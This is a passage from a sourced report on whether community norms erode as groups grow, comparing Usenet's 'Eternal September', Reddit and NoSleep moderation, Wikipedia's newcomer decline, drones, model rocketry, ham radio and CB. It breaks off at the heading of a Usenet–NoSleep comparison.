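Other pilots have flown near fires since. In *Busy airspace*, a US Forest Service item, Avitt (2026) describes a record number of consumer drones keeping firefighters on the ground. The item does not show whether the end of geofencing was to blame, because it does not compare drones with and without the block, and fire seasons vary a good deal.

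In rocketry, the associations control the safeguard and can withdraw a motor's certification. But no law or association required DJI to keep its drones' geofence, so the company could remove it with a software update.

### The rules in December 2026

Recreational flyers still have to register, pass the test, use Remote ID and keep the drone in sight. The FAA's current work concerns companies that want to fly beyond the pilot's view, for purposes such as delivery. These companies now need individual waivers, and the agency had approved more than 1,000 by December 2025, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026).

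A new set of rules, Part 108, would make such flights routine. The FAA published its proposal in August 2025 and has until 7 December 2026 by law to issue the final version. On 3 December the final version was still under White House review, where it had been since July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States* describes the Federal Communications Commission's ban on foreign-made drones. The ban is meant to protect national security and strengthen American industry, so it does little about how people fly the drones they already own.

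The Part 108 proposal would also change who gives way to whom. In 1981 the FAA asked hobbyists to keep clear of full-size aircraft. The proposal would in some circumstances require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to yield to a commercial drone. This would not apply near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most crowded areas.

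## Did newcomers destroy the customs of Usenet?

Newcomers probably did less damage to Usenet's customs than its veterans believed. The customs were already failing when America Online (AOL) subscribers, who usually get the blame, gained access in 1994. A handful of advertisers then caused trouble that teaching the customs could not have prevented. Nobody seems to have counted breaches of custom before and after the influx, so these conclusions rest on the order of events and on what people wrote at the time.

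### A network without an owner

In 1979 only organisations doing federally funded research could use ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Graduate students at Duke University and the University of North Carolina set up Usenet as an alternative, according to American Heritage's *… And Then There Was Usenet*. People posted messages to newsgroups on particular subjects, such as rec.boats. Each post went to the writer's local server, a computer that stored messages for everyone at that site and sent copies to other servers, which passed them on in turn. In the early years the servers telephoned each other at night, when calls were cheap, and a post could take a week to reach every site. Servers in Australia received theirs on tape by airmail. By 1987 Usenet linked about 5,000 sites and carried about 1,000 posts a day.

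Usenet's customs were mostly written down, but in several places. *How to Use USENET Effectively* collected them for newcomers, who were supposed to understand the whole document before even thinking about posting. The *usenet primer* advised writers to be brief, to choose descriptive titles, and to remember that most readers would judge them only by their posts. In *Origin of the term "spam" to mean net abuse*, Templeton recalls that people often answered a question by private email and the asker then posted a summary, which spared everyone else a dozen similar replies.

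People who ignored the customs might get a polite correction or a "flame", an angry message. Users and administrators also had some technical tools.

| Tool | Who used it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| List of frequently asked questions (FAQ) | Volunteers in a newsgroup | Answered common questions in advance |
| Kill file | Any reader | Hid posts by chosen people from that reader |
| Moderated group | The group's moderator | Kept out posts that the moderator had not approved |
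| Cancel message | Normally only the post's author | Told servers to delete a post |
| Usenet Death Penalty | Groups of server administrators | Deleted or ignored all posts from an internet provider |

None of these tools could expel one person from all of Usenet. But most early users got their access from a university or employer, which could take it away. Some institutions also controlled who could post. A former student at the University of Waterloo in Canada recalled that junior students could only read Usenet, and that most people understood its culture by the time they were allowed to post. This restriction was the closest thing Usenet had to ham radio's licence exam, and people who bought access from a company could skip it.

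### The September that never ended

In the standard story, a new class of university students discovered Usenet every September. They posted in the wrong groups and asked questions that the FAQs already answered. Established users corrected or flamed them, and within a few months most had learned the customs or left. Then commercial services brought in home users all year round, and the established users could no longer teach them all. Motherboard and Smith's *No More Eternal Septembers* (2020) both date the change to September 1993, when AOL supposedly opened Usenet to its subscribers.

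Kevin Driscoll's *Do we misremember Eternal September?* shows that AOL opened its gateway to Usenet on 28 February 1994, after weeks of testing, and not in September 1993. In January 1994, before the gateway opened, members of a group about computer folklore were discussing the longest thread in Usenet's history, and one asked whether to count the repetitive threads that students started each autumn. Dave Fischer, an artist, joked that September 1993 would go down in history as "the September that never ended". Nobody in the thread mentioned AOL, though some recalled earlier panics over gateways from CompuServe, a commercial service, and FidoNet, a network of hobbyists' bulletin boards.

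The joke was still partly about commercial access, since earlier that month Fischer had used a similar phrase about subscribers to Delphi, another paid service. AOL therefore arrived late in a longer expansion.

The written etiquette had been failing for even longer. Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, had posted guides for newcomers since about 1982. He gave this up in April 1993, ten months before AOL's gateway opened. In *That's all, folks* (Spafford, 1993), he complained that users were purposely rude, sent the same post to too many groups, and kept asking questions that his guides answered. His efforts had felt increasingly futile to him for several years.

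Spafford was a tired veteran, the sort of witness most prone to the illusion of moral decline, but he had one piece of evidence beyond his own impressions. Some years earlier he had stopped posting the guides for up to four months, and only a few people had noticed, which suggests that few relied on them even then. When he quit, two other volunteers took over, so the custom of posting the guides survived.

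### What went wrong with AOL's subscribers

On the day the gateway opened, Dippold (1994) warned other users in *Incoming Alert* that about 600,000 beginners were on their way. One person who replied kept an FAQ and planned to email it to newcomers who posted in the wrong place. He asked others to explain mistakes calmly instead of flaming. Another argued that newcomers adopt a group's habits if they arrive slowly, but bring in their own if too many come at once. Ham radio's exam may have helped preserve its customs by slowing the arrival of newcomers.

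It is hard to isolate the effect of the number of newcomers because AOL's software caused many of the worst breaches. Within days, people were seeing the same post from an AOL subscriber eight to fifteen times. The system was so slow that users saw no sign that their post had been sent, so they pressed "Send" again, and the software queued each press as a separate post. Driscoll adds that AOL made it hard for users to quote the message they were answering. AOL also automatically subscribed its customers to a group meant for the best posts on the internet, where beginners asked about potato farming and cold remedies.

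AOL had tried to teach its customers netiquette. Participants in Dippold's thread found that it displayed guides prominently, and one who had expected worse praised the company for it. Another said that Delphi gave its newcomers little more than a warning about adult material. AOL's customers could still break the rules after reading them, by pressing a button twice.

Some of the hostility had little to do with conduct. Each post showed the writer's provider in the address, and old users looked down on "aol.com". Driscoll quotes a letter to The Washington Post saying that they dismissed AOL's subscribers as "morons" and "McDonald's clientele". Users of CompuServe and Delphi, which served business users and computer enthusiasts, got milder treatment. Yet one participant in the 1994 thread who knew both AOL and Delphi thought that AOL's subscribers had much better manners. This is only one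 person's opinion, but it suggests that the contempt depended more on status than on behaviour.

The snobbery was also older than AOL. According to American Heritage, ARPANET users had mocked the addresses of Usenet's own founding generation. The volume of complaints a month after AOL opened its gateway was weak evidence of how the newcomers behaved. Time's *Battle for the Soul of the Internet* predicted in July 1994 that AOL's subscribers would complain the loudest about the next wave.

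### An advertisement in every group

Six weeks after AOL's subscribers arrived, two Arizona lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their services for a US green card lottery in nearly every active newsgroup. Time put the number at some 5,500 groups, and Washington Technology's *Death of a Culture?* (1994) put it at about 6,000. Usenet let people list several groups on one post, so readers saw it only once. Canter and Siegel used a program that posted a separate copy to each group, so people who followed twenty groups saw the advertisement twenty times.

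Their message was the first large commercial spam, but not the first mass posting. In May 1988, according to Templeton, a man begged for money for college in as many groups as he could find. In January 1994 a system administrator at Andrews University posted a warning of the return of Jesus to every newsgroup. He had the sort of university job and address that veterans respected, so inexperience was not the problem.

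Usenet's users punished the lawyers with more than 35,000 messages, most of them angry. The flood repeatedly crashed the computers of their provider, the small company Internet Direct, and cut off its other customers. Internet Direct closed the lawyers' account after three days. Canter and Siegel said that the advertisement had brought in $100,000 of business, promised to do it again, and later published a book on the method. Their reputation among Usenet's users mattered little to them, and the uproar gave them free publicity.

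A Norwegian programmer responded with a "cancelbot", which searched for the lawyers' mass postings and deleted them. This broke an older Usenet custom, under which cancelling other people's posts was a serious offence. A year earlier, an administrator named Richard Depew had caused a dispute by proposing that moderators delete posts after they appeared. A bug in his test program made it post 200 messages in a row to a group about running the network. Templeton thinks the people who complained about it were the first to call unwanted Usenet posts "spam". Volunteers later controlled spam with better versions of Depew's idea.

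### Punishing the provider

Anyone who lost an account could buy another elsewhere, so the volunteers began to pressure the companies that sold access. On 1 August 1997 a group of administrators imposed a Usenet Death Penalty on UUNET, then the world's largest internet provider, for failing to control spam from its dial-up accounts. CNN's *Spamming Leads to UUNET 'Death Penalty'* (1997) quoted an opponent who called it the worst censorship the internet had seen and argued that free speech covered even unsolicited advertising.

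UUNET (1997) called the penalty mistaken and illegal, but announced in the same statement that it would filter posts from senders it could not identify. It sold much of its access through smaller companies, and more than 99% of its spam investigations involved their customers. The penalty therefore gave UUNET a reason to put pressure on these companies, which the volunteers could not easily reach.

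The administrators lifted the penalty within a week, citing a "dramatic decrease" in spam from UUNET. *Vigilantes Grant UUNET Stay of Execution* (1997) reports that their spokesman attributed the decrease partly to the company and partly to spammers moving to other providers, so spam may have fallen less across Usenet as a whole. The threat still worked in 2000, when early estimates reported by The Register (2000) showed spam from the provider Excite@Home falling to about a tenth of its earlier level within a week. The Register's *blueyonder escapes Usenet death row* (2002) describes how the British provider blueyonder stopped its own customers' posts from spreading that year, before a penalty could begin.

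The administrators had no legal authority, but they controlled something providers wanted, much as rocketry's associations do when they certify motors. Their control was incomplete because each server's owner chose whether to obey cancel messages. AOL and EarthLink ignored them, according to Internet News' *Usenet Death Penalty Called for @Home*, so their customers still saw the posts.

Enforcement also took a lot of work. On the day the UUNET penalty began, one administrator's system handled a million messages: 40% spam, 40% cancel messages and 20% legitimate posts. This was one system on an unusual day, but if those proportions were typical, volunteers were issuing two cancel messages for every legitimate post. The following year, some of them went on strike to make providers do more. In Internet News' *Anti-Spam Moratorium Targets ISPs*, one compared the work to trench warfare. If erosion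 means that rules take more effort to enforce, Usenet's rules had eroded badly.

### A ruined commons or a closed club?

Usenet can be seen as a commons, a shared resource that people can ruin by each taking a little too much. In *Managing the Virtual Commons*, Kollock and Smith (1994) were already analysing online groups this way in January 1994, before AOL's gateway opened. In a 1995 essay that Smith quotes, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attributed hostility to newcomers less to elitism than to fear that Usenet would fall apart.

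Driscoll prefers to call Eternal September an "instructive failure". In his reading, Usenet's users failed to make room for a more varied public, which then built communities elsewhere. Fischer came to a similar view, telling Motherboard in 2015 that older users had "flamed into submission" anyone who ignored netiquette, and that members of an "elitist clique" often believe they are in an open, welcoming community.

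The evidence for Driscoll's reading is good on how old users treated newcomers in 1994 but weaker on the consequences, since nobody has shown how many people left because of the insults and how many left because they found the Web easier to use. The commons reading fits the later years better, with advertisers as the main culprits. Templeton describes how spammers collected email addresses from Usenet posts, which led people to hide their addresses or stop posting. That broke the custom of replying by email, the clearest case of a Usenet custom ending for an identifiable reason.

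Veterans who wrote down their memories in 2002 and 2003 disagreed about when the decline happened. One placed the AOL "assault" in 1992–94, partly before AOL had access, and another dated the "Great September" to 1996. A woman who had joined in 1984 saw no real change in the newsgroups except the number of messages, though she hated the spam. Systematic measurement may not settle the matter either. *Faith, friendships and feuds on the forums* (Kinnear, 2025) is a computational study of incivility in Usenet's religious discussions, but its archives run from about 1981 to 1991 and from about 2003 to 2015, so they don't cover the influx. Researchers have studied growth more closely on Wikipedia and Reddit, for example in *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (2016).

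### Where the users went

Some experienced users moved to smaller services that restricted access. Time described the WELL, a San Francisco discussion service that required a password or a credit card, and a similar one on the East Coast that gave women free accounts to improve the tone. In 1998 a group of veterans started Usenet II, whose servers exchanged posts only with others that followed its rules, but it never replaced the original. Most newcomers went to the Web, where forums and later sites such as Reddit took over much of what newsgroups had done. A site's owner could delete a post or ban an account without needing the operators of thousands of other servers to cooperate.

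Writers continued to write etiquette guides. Hambridge (1995) published *Netiquette Guidelines*, a short code that organisations could adapt for their own users, and stated that it was not an official standard.

Google Groups, which let people easily use Usenet through a web browser, stopped supporting new Usenet posts in February 2024, according to doc.surf's *usenet death penalty*. Its archive of old posts is still readable, including the thread in which users argued about AOL. Usenet survives on independent servers, including a free one called Eternal September.

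## Does growth by itself lower standards in online communities?

Growth by itself does not seem to make members of an online community behave much worse. But larger communities remove more comments per member, and at least one enforced its rules so strictly that it drove away well-meaning newcomers it needed. This evidence is better than the evidence from Usenet because newer sites keep records of almost every comment. Most of it comes from Wikipedia and from Reddit, a discussion site made up of many thousands of groups called subreddits, each with its own subject, rules and volunteer moderators who can remove comments and ban users.

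### Ten groups on the default list

The effects of growth are hard to study because whatever attracts newcomers to a group may also change it in other ways. Reddit's default groups offered a way around this problem. Every new user followed them automatically, and administrators chose which groups to add, so a group that became a default grew suddenly for reasons largely outside its members' control. One of them, NotTheOnion, had about 240,000 subscribers in May 2014 and more than 3 million a year later.

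In *Better When It Was Smaller?*, Lin, Salehi and colleagues (2017) analysed 45.7 million comments from ten groups that joined the list in 2013 or 2014. They compared the year before the change with a six-month transition and with the year after that. They compared comment scores (upvotes minus downvotes) and counted complaints by searching for phrases such as "stupid post" and "troll post". They also used a statistical model of word use to test whether each group's subject matter was becoming more like the rest of Reddit's.

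| Measure, compared with the year before | Six-month transition | Following year |
|---|---|---|
| Average comment score | down 0.35 points | up 0.30 points |
| Share of comments that complain about quality | down 0.11 percentage points | down 0.10 percentage points |
| Distinctness of subject matter | no significant change | no significant change |

These changes are small relative to the model's baseline score of about 4.9 and complaint rate of about 1.2%. The dip in scores suggests that growth did some harm, but it did not last.

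The rise in scores is weaker evidence that the groups improved. A score is a total, not a percentage, so extra voters may raise it even if the comments are no better. Lin and colleagues looked at Facepalm, a similar group that was never on the list, and its scores rose steadily without a major dip. This suggests the influx caused the dip, but the later rise may have happened anyway.

The researchers did not separate old members' votes from newcomers' either. Newcomers, who had no earlier period to compare with the present, may have outnumbered unhappy veterans. Reddit's administrators also chose the groups, presumably favouring healthy ones with broad appeal, so a small specialist group might cope less well with growth.

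The clearest lasting change was that as a group grew, its members concentrated their comments on a smaller proportion of posts. A statistic that falls as comments become more concentrated dropped by about 30% for every tenfold increase in active members. A newcomer's post in a large group is therefore more likely to go unnoticed, even if everyone follows the rules.

### Pretending that the stories are true

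NoSleep, another of the ten groups, is for horror stories and has an unusually fragile custom. Commenters must act as if the stories are true, so asking whether one really happened or praising the author for a "nice story" breaks the rules. NoSleep had about 240,000 subscribers when it joined the default list in May 2014. That number doubled within a month and reached 7.8 million by October 2016.

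*Surviving an "Eternal September"* draws on interviews with twelve people who knew NoSleep, four of them moderators. The interviewees thought the group had survived the influx without major damage, and they gave much of the credit to the moderators' consistency. The group had about a dozen moderators when the influx began, and they recruited more. They discussed draft announcements in a private group so that they would all enforce the same rules.

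Ordinary members helped by downvoting comments that broke the illusion, because Reddit hides comments with low enough scores. Downvoting takes even less effort than the gossip that Shasta County's ranchers used. It also avoids the problem ham radio operators had with Myron Premus, whose on-air rebukes became a nuisance themselves.

Software made the rules harder to break by accident. The empty comment box displayed a reminder of them, and the group's settings limited each author to one story a day. A program called AutoModerator flagged likely breaches for the moderators. People who had broken a rule by mistake could correct their story and resubmit it.

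Subscriber totals overstate how many newcomers moderators had to handle. Lin and colleagues counted the people who commented each month and found that the number on NoSleep jumped when it joined the list but grew by only about 8% over the following year. Most of the new subscribers apparently never commented. The moderators therefore had to teach one large group of active newcomers, which is easier than teaching a group that keeps growing.

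After the influx, the moderators kept order partly by tightening a rule that stories must be believable and banning supernatural ones about things like demons and vampires. This stopped newcomers from posting implausible stories, but it also annoyed experienced writers who thought they could make a demon believable. One said he now contributed less often. Another member found the comments pleasantly free of trolling but not very natural. So the group kept up compliance partly by changing the norm.

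These interviews cannot show how common NoSleep's success is. The researchers found only one former member to interview, and acknowledged that people whom the influx had driven away might have described it differently. A third of the interviewees were moderators, who had some reason to think that moderation worked. The study also did not compare NoSleep with a group that had the same tools and collapsed.

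### Twice as many removals per member

If larger groups need more enforcement per member, the number of comments moderators remove should rise faster than membership. Bhattacharya, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Bottom-up Systems at Scale*, tested this using 2015–2020 records from 107,006 Reddit groups, which ranged from ten to more than ten million active users. They fitted Y = Y0 × N^β, where N is the number of active users in a group, Y is the number of removed comments or of some other action, and Y0 is a constant that sets the general level.

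The exponent β determines how fast Y grows with N. If β is 1, a group twice as large has twice as many removals. If β is above 1, removals grow faster than membership, and if it is below 1, they grow more slowly. When one group is 100 times as large as another, dividing the larger group's equation by the smaller group's cancels Y0 and leaves 100^β, the ratio of their removals. If β is 1.18, for example, the larger group has about 229 times as many removals, or about 2.3 times as many per member.

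| Action | Estimated β | Total in a group 100 times larger | Per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 1.12 | 174 times | 1.7 times |
| Removed comments | 1.16–1.18 | 209–229 times | 2.1–2.3 times |
| Comments posted by bots | 0.95–0.98 | 79–91 times | 0.8–0.9 times |

The lower estimate for removals covers all the groups, and the higher one covers 2,828 groups with subject labels. The margins of error for bots include 1, so automated comments may grow only in proportion to membership.

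Moderators in the larger group would have to remove comments more than twice as fast, or recruit more than 200 times as many people, unless software did more of the work. Most of the extra work seems to come from people commenting more. Members of large groups write 1.7 times as many comments each, so the proportion of comments removed is only a fifth to a third higher. Even this difference is uncertain, because the margins of error for comments and removals overlap.

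Removals also depend on how much effort goes into enforcement. The average group had 0.026 removed comments in 2014 and 197 in 2015, a rise of more than 7,000-fold, while the number of comments showed no comparable jump. Reddit adopted a formal content policy and made AutoModerator part of the site in 2015, so the rise does not mean that users' behavior worsened on the same scale. Bhattacharya and colleagues started their main analysis that year because of these changes.

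The equation compares groups of different sizes at roughly the same time, so it does not directly show what happens to one group as it grows. Removals also depend heavily on subject matter. The groups for news and politics had far more than their size predicted, and a group for pictures of loading icons had far fewer. The researchers did not measure whether members were happy with how moderators ran their groups.

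When a group stepped up enforcement from one year to the next, it also tended to rely more on removals and bots and less on discussion. This matters because newcomers can learn a custom more easily from a conversation than from a deleted comment.

### Averages that fall while nobody gets worse

The average Reddit comment was a fifth shorter in 2014 than in 2007, which seems to support the many users who believe the site is getting worse. But in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2015) grouped users by the year they first posted and found that those who stayed wrote longer comments over time. The table gives some of their averages, presumably in characters.

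| Year of comments | Users who joined in 2008 | Joined in 2010 | Joined in 2012 | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 204 | 184 | – | 193 |
| 2012 | 221 | 197 | 167 | 178 |
| 2014 | 229 | 204 | 172 | 176 |

Average comment length fell overall because each new generation started with shorter comments and was much larger than the one before. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Later generations also posted less often than earlier ones and did not catch up.

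The typical comment became shorter, but not because people were making less effort than before. Similarly, if newcomers break a rule more often than veterans, breaches per user will rise during an influx even if each person's conduct improves with experience. This is why it matters that Lin and colleagues did not separate old and new members.

Comment length is only a rough measure of effort, and a short comment may be better than a long one. Early users were also probably the most enthusiastic about the site. Still, each new generation's first comments were about as long as the comments on the site the month before, which fits the idea that newcomers copy what they see. If they do, a change in behaviour can become the example for the next arrivals, as Bicchieri's account of norms would predict.

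Longtime members may also notice change because they themselves have stopped adapting. The survey *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015) describes a study of how people wrote on two beer-review sites. New members first picked up the community's language, then stopped adapting while it kept changing. According to Kilgarriff, in *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, members typically stopped adapting about a third of the way through their time on the site, whether they stayed for one year or ten.

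The pattern concerns vocabulary rather than conduct, and beer reviewers may not be typical. But it suggests another reason, besides the illusion of moral decline, to discount veterans' complaints. They compare the group with the version they learned as newcomers, and it would probably have drifted from that version even without a large influx.

### How Wikipedia lost its newcomers

The number of active volunteer editors on Wikipedia grew from hundreds in 2001 to a peak of 56,400 in March 2007, then began to fall. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) argues that editors' response to growth caused part of the decline.

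The researchers took a random sample of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Experienced editors helped them judge whether each person's first edits were vandalism, jokes, well-meant mistakes or valuable work, without knowing when the edits were made. The share of newcomers who meant well fell from 92% in early 2005 to 80% in early 2006, then stayed roughly level. Growth therefore did bring in a larger share of troublemakers at first, and editors had a reason to be stricter.

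Editors nevertheless became much harder on newcomers who meant well. In early 2006, 6.1% of them had an edit undone in their first session, and a year later 18.2% did. Over the same period, the share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%, and it did not recover. Each half-year's sample was only about 80 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Among the 1,708 well-meaning newcomers in the sample, those who had an edit undone had about 40% lower odds of staying, after controlling for how much they had edited and when they joined. This is a correlation, and the people whose edits were rejected may have been less suited to Wikipedia anyway. The year of joining also mattered independently of rejection, so something else was driving people away too. Newcomers may have found less to do as the encyclopedia filled up. However, the researchers thought most of the rejections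 came from misunderstanding the community's norms, which someone could have explained.

Wikipedia newcomers who questioned the undoing of their edits often got no reply. Volunteers had built software to cope with vandalism, and by 2012 one bot was undoing more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, half of them within five seconds. Another program, Huggle, let a person approve or reject edits with a single click. By custom, someone whose edit was undone should raise the matter on the article's discussion page. Newcomers who did so after a Huggle user rejected their work got a reply only 7% of the time. Editors who undid edits by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010, down from 67% in 2005.

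The rules also became harder to change. Editors accepted 27 of 217 proposals for new policies in 2005, and 24 of 348 in 2006. By 2011 there were only 16 proposals. Changes to existing policies were increasingly likely to be rejected too, especially if they came from newer editors. Later editors therefore had to follow norms that earlier editors had written.

Wikipedia does not seem to be a special case. *Is English Wikipedia's 'rise and decline' typical?* (TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill, 2018) is a replication using 769 wikis on Wikia, a site that hosts wikis on many subjects. There too, newcomers had more of their edits undone over time and were less likely to continue, and the two trends were related. But a decline after rapid growth does not prove that growth was the cause. Benjamin Mako Hill's team found that successful sites with volunteer-produced content, though very different in size,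 tended to grow steeply and then, after five to seven years, receive gradually fewer new contributions (University of Washington, 2025). If small and large sites follow a similar timetable, size alone is unlikely to explain the decline.

### Strict enforcement or new members

NoSleep and Wikipedia both enforced their rules more strictly as they grew, with apparently different results. One likely reason is that they needed different things from newcomers. A horror-story group can do well with millions of silent readers and a modest number of writers, but an encyclopedia needs a steady supply of new editors to replace those who leave. NoSleep also let people fix their mistakes, and one member described learning the rules from a moderator who intervened. Wikipedia newcomers whose edits were removed with a click and whose questions went unanswered had much less chance to learn.

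The researchers who studied NoSleep saw the same trade-off and warned that measures which prevent disaster during rapid growth may be unsuitable, and hard to undo, once growth slows. Wikipedia's tools and policies, for example, were already in place when its growth stopped.

Some remedies have helped Wikipedia keep more newcomers. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) reviews several attempts. Newcomers whom editors invited to the Teahouse, a place to ask questions, were more likely to continue editing. Those who used MoodBar, a feature for telling experienced editors how their editing was going and getting a reply, were slightly more likely to continue. Other schemes had no effect on retention or helped only certain groups. The Teahouse and MoodBar both put newcomers in touch with a person, as ham radio's volunteer examiners do.

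The review also reports earlier evidence that undoing newcomers' edits made them less likely to stay, even when the decision was justified. A group can therefore lose newcomers even if it enforces its rules accurately, and the risk increases as the group grows and has to make more corrections.

### Where new rules come from

A community's list of rules can grow even when conduct has not got worse. For *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 40 people who ran 34 communities on Reddit, fan wikis and the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers. Few of them had written their first rules from scratch. Most had looked for a template in another community, and some Fediverse leaders had copied a whole set of rules unchanged.

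Fediverse leaders had a particular reason to copy each other's rules. Anyone who runs a server can block another server, so owners want to look responsible to each other. Several leaders had borrowed the rules of mastodon.social, a large early server run by the developer of the software that many of them used. An owner may therefore have adopted a rule against harassment to reassure other owners, rather than because anyone had been harassed.

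Growth did prompt some new rules, often because of people who meant no harm. The leader of a wiki about fashions and trends banned pages about people's own styles after an influx of newcomers wrote them. A server for musicians in one city limited self-promotion because advertisements from local artists were crowding out conversation. A Reddit group confined discussion of COVID-19 to a single thread after people began posting about the pandemic every few seconds. In each case, behaviour that was harmless from a few people became a problem when many did it.

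Some communities had no such pressure. One Fediverse leader almost never opened registration to the public, and said the server had never needed to change its rules. Leaders sometimes loosened rules when activity fell. At one fan wiki, leaders relaxed some requirements after members complained that they felt "kind of suffocated". The interviews relied on leaders' memories and did not include ordinary members, so they are better evidence of why leaders wrote rules than of whether the rules worked.

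People who dislike what growth does to a group can also look for a smaller one. TeBlunthuis, Kiene and colleagues (2022), in *No Community Can Do Everything*, interviewed 20 people who used several Reddit groups on similar subjects. The interviewees wanted specific information, the company of people like themselves, and the largest possible audience, but a group that was good for one of these tended to be worse for the others. Rock climbers, for example, had a general group with about 936,000 subscribers and another, climbharder, with about 117,000.

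If a large group's most demanding members move to a smaller one, it becomes harder to judge whether the large group's standards have fallen. It may record fewer complaints because the people who would have complained have left. The old standards may survive in the smaller group, much as the model aircraft clubs kept their customs at their own fields.

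## What separates the rules that lasted from those that failed?

Rules mostly lasted where somebody with a stake in good conduct controlled something that newcomers needed, such as rocket motors or a place to post. Rules were also more likely to last if they let newcomers do what they had joined to do. No single feature, such as an exam or a traceable identity, explains why some rules lasted and others failed.

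The table compares six cases. Its last column uses the five meanings of erosion: more breaches per user, more harm per use, more enforcement work, a changed norm, and more complaints from longtime members.

| Case | Entry test | Supply control | Traceability | Who suffers the harm | What members lose if the group misbehaves | Speed of growth | Legal backing | What happened to the norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
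| Ham radio | Exam for each licence class | None on who buys a radio | Call sign in a public database | Other hams | Goodwill of the FCC, which allots frequencies | Rarely above a tenth a year | FCC can withhold licences | Seem to have held; breaches uncounted; Morse test dropped; complaints in the 1990s and 2015 |
| CB | None | Power limits on sets | Call sign, seldom used | Other users, neighbours' television | Little | More than doubled yearly, 1975–77 | Fines, usually cut from $100 to $25 until 1975 | About 95% of operators in breach by the mid-1970s; FCC then relaxed the rules |
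| Model rocketry | None for small motors; certification for large | Tested factory motors | None for small rockets | Flyers and people nearby | Exemptions from explosives rules, insurance, fields | No yearly figures | Fire codes in many states | Seem to have held; breaches uncounted; few reported injuries; open revisions |
| Drones | None until 2021, then an online lesson | Maker's flight limits until 2025 | Register and Remote ID, hard for police to use | Aircrews, people on the ground | Clubs lost their exemption; lone flyers lose little | Over a million registrations in about two years | Weak from 2012 to 2018, then federal rules | Clubs kept their customs; most newcomers never joined; breaches uncounted |
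| Usenet | None, though some universities restricted posting | Providers could close accounts | Address, easily replaced | Other readers, providers | Readable newsgroups | 600,000 beginners expected in 1994 | None | Much more enforcement work; some customs ended; many complaints |
| NoSleep | None | Moderators and software filter posts | Account name | Readers and writers | The pretence that stories are true | Subscribers doubled in a month | None | Held, with more moderators and a stricter norm |

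### Ham radio against Citizens Band

The number of operators explains little of why ham radio's rules lasted and CB's failed. CB had between 840,000 and 890,000 licences from 1968 to 1973, when breaches were already common, and ham radio has about 735,000 today. Nobody has sampled ham conduct as the FCC sampled CB's, but the ham league's monitors listened for some 3,900 hours in one month and sent only ten notices. They would probably have sent many more if nineteen in twenty ham operators were breaking a rule, as on CB.

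Speed of growth fits the pair better, but CB's sales boom came after its rules had failed. According to AP's *CB Radio Guide* (1977), sales of sets first passed a million in 1973, more than doubled in 1974, and doubled again in each of the next two years. The number of licences had barely changed in the five years before that, which gave the FCC time to restore order. Yet in 1974 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel still described violations as commonplace.

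Fast growth may have damaged CB's customs early on. CB gained nearly 700,000 licences in its first six years, a total that ham radio took about eight decades to reach. This comparison weakens the idea that a late rush ruined CB's customs, but not the idea that customs need time to form.

Anonymity is also a weaker explanation than it seems, because the law required call signs on both services. CB users who chatted illegally had a reason to hide, so anonymity was partly a result of rule-breaking as well as a cause. The records behind the call signs were also poor. In *C B Radio*, FCC commissioner Quello (1976) mentioned 5,000 to 6,000 paid-for licences that the post office had returned, mostly because of wrong or outdated addresses.

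CB also had state support on paper. GAO found that the FCC revoked 282 CB licences and issued 85 cease-and-desist orders between 1972 and 1974. But the agency could not revoke someone's licence for refusing to pay a fine, and its inspectors had little protection. In Columbus, Ohio, a CB operator hit an inspector and threatened to use a gun, and the city attorney declined to prosecute.

Ham radio and CB fit the idea that an entry test helps rules last, because hams took an exam and CB users did not. But hams also had clubs, a longer history, and rules that allowed them to chat, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the exam. Britain offers a small check on how much CB's ban on chat mattered. People there had been using CB for years before the government legalised it in 1981. A rule against something that people have already bought the equipment to do seems hard to maintain, with or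 without an exam.

### Rockets against drones

Comparison with model rocketry makes the exam look less important. A child can launch a small rocket without a test, and hobbyists still appear to follow the safety code. Recreational drone flyers have had to pass a test since 2021, but nobody has shown that their conduct has improved.

Traceability doesn't explain the difference between model rockets and drones either. Nobody can trace a small rocket in a park to its owner, while drones have a federal register and an electronic number plate. The two hobbies are also similar in size. More than a million people a year were using Estes rockets by 2012, and the FAA estimates that about 1.6 million recreational drones were in use in 2025.

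Products that need no skill do not by themselves explain why the drone rules failed. The self-levelling drone let beginners do without a club, but the factory-made motor had done the same for rocketry half a century earlier. The National Association of Rocketry had about one member for every 170 Estes users, while the Academy of Model Aeronautics had about one for every three registered drone flyers, so drone flyers were, if anything, closer to an organised club. Bypassing the club mattered more for drones because the clubs' rules depended on instructors and fields, whereas rocketry had already moved its most important rule into the motor.

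Companies were central to both rocketry and drone flying, but their different incentives may explain why the rules lasted in one and failed in the other. A rocket motor burns up in one flight, so the flyer has to buy the next one from a certified maker. The maker needs the associations' approval, and a run of injuries could endanger the legal exemptions it benefits from. DJI could still change its drones through software updates after selling them, but no association could punish it for removing the flight limits. CB radio was the worst case, because manufacturers could make money by helping users break the rules. They advertised amplifiers specifically for CB sets, and GAO found some for less than $85 that boosted power to about ten times the legal limit.

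A lack of government support fits the contrast between model rocketry and drones better than the other explanations do. Congress barred the FAA from making rules for most hobby flyers in 2012, a year before the Phantom drone went on sale, whereas many states had already written the rocketry code into fire law. However, fire marshals don't patrol parks, and drone flying did not become visibly more orderly after Congress restored the FAA's powers in 2018. The law probably helped rocketry by shaping what manufacturers could sell.

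This comparison of rockets and drones has a serious weakness, because the evidence on rockets is mostly about injuries and the evidence on drones is mostly about sightings. A careless rocket launch in an empty park goes unreported, but an airline crew alarmed by a drone near an airport can report it. Rocketry's code may also look stronger than the drone rules because small rockets do little damage even when flyers break the code.

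### Usenet against NoSleep

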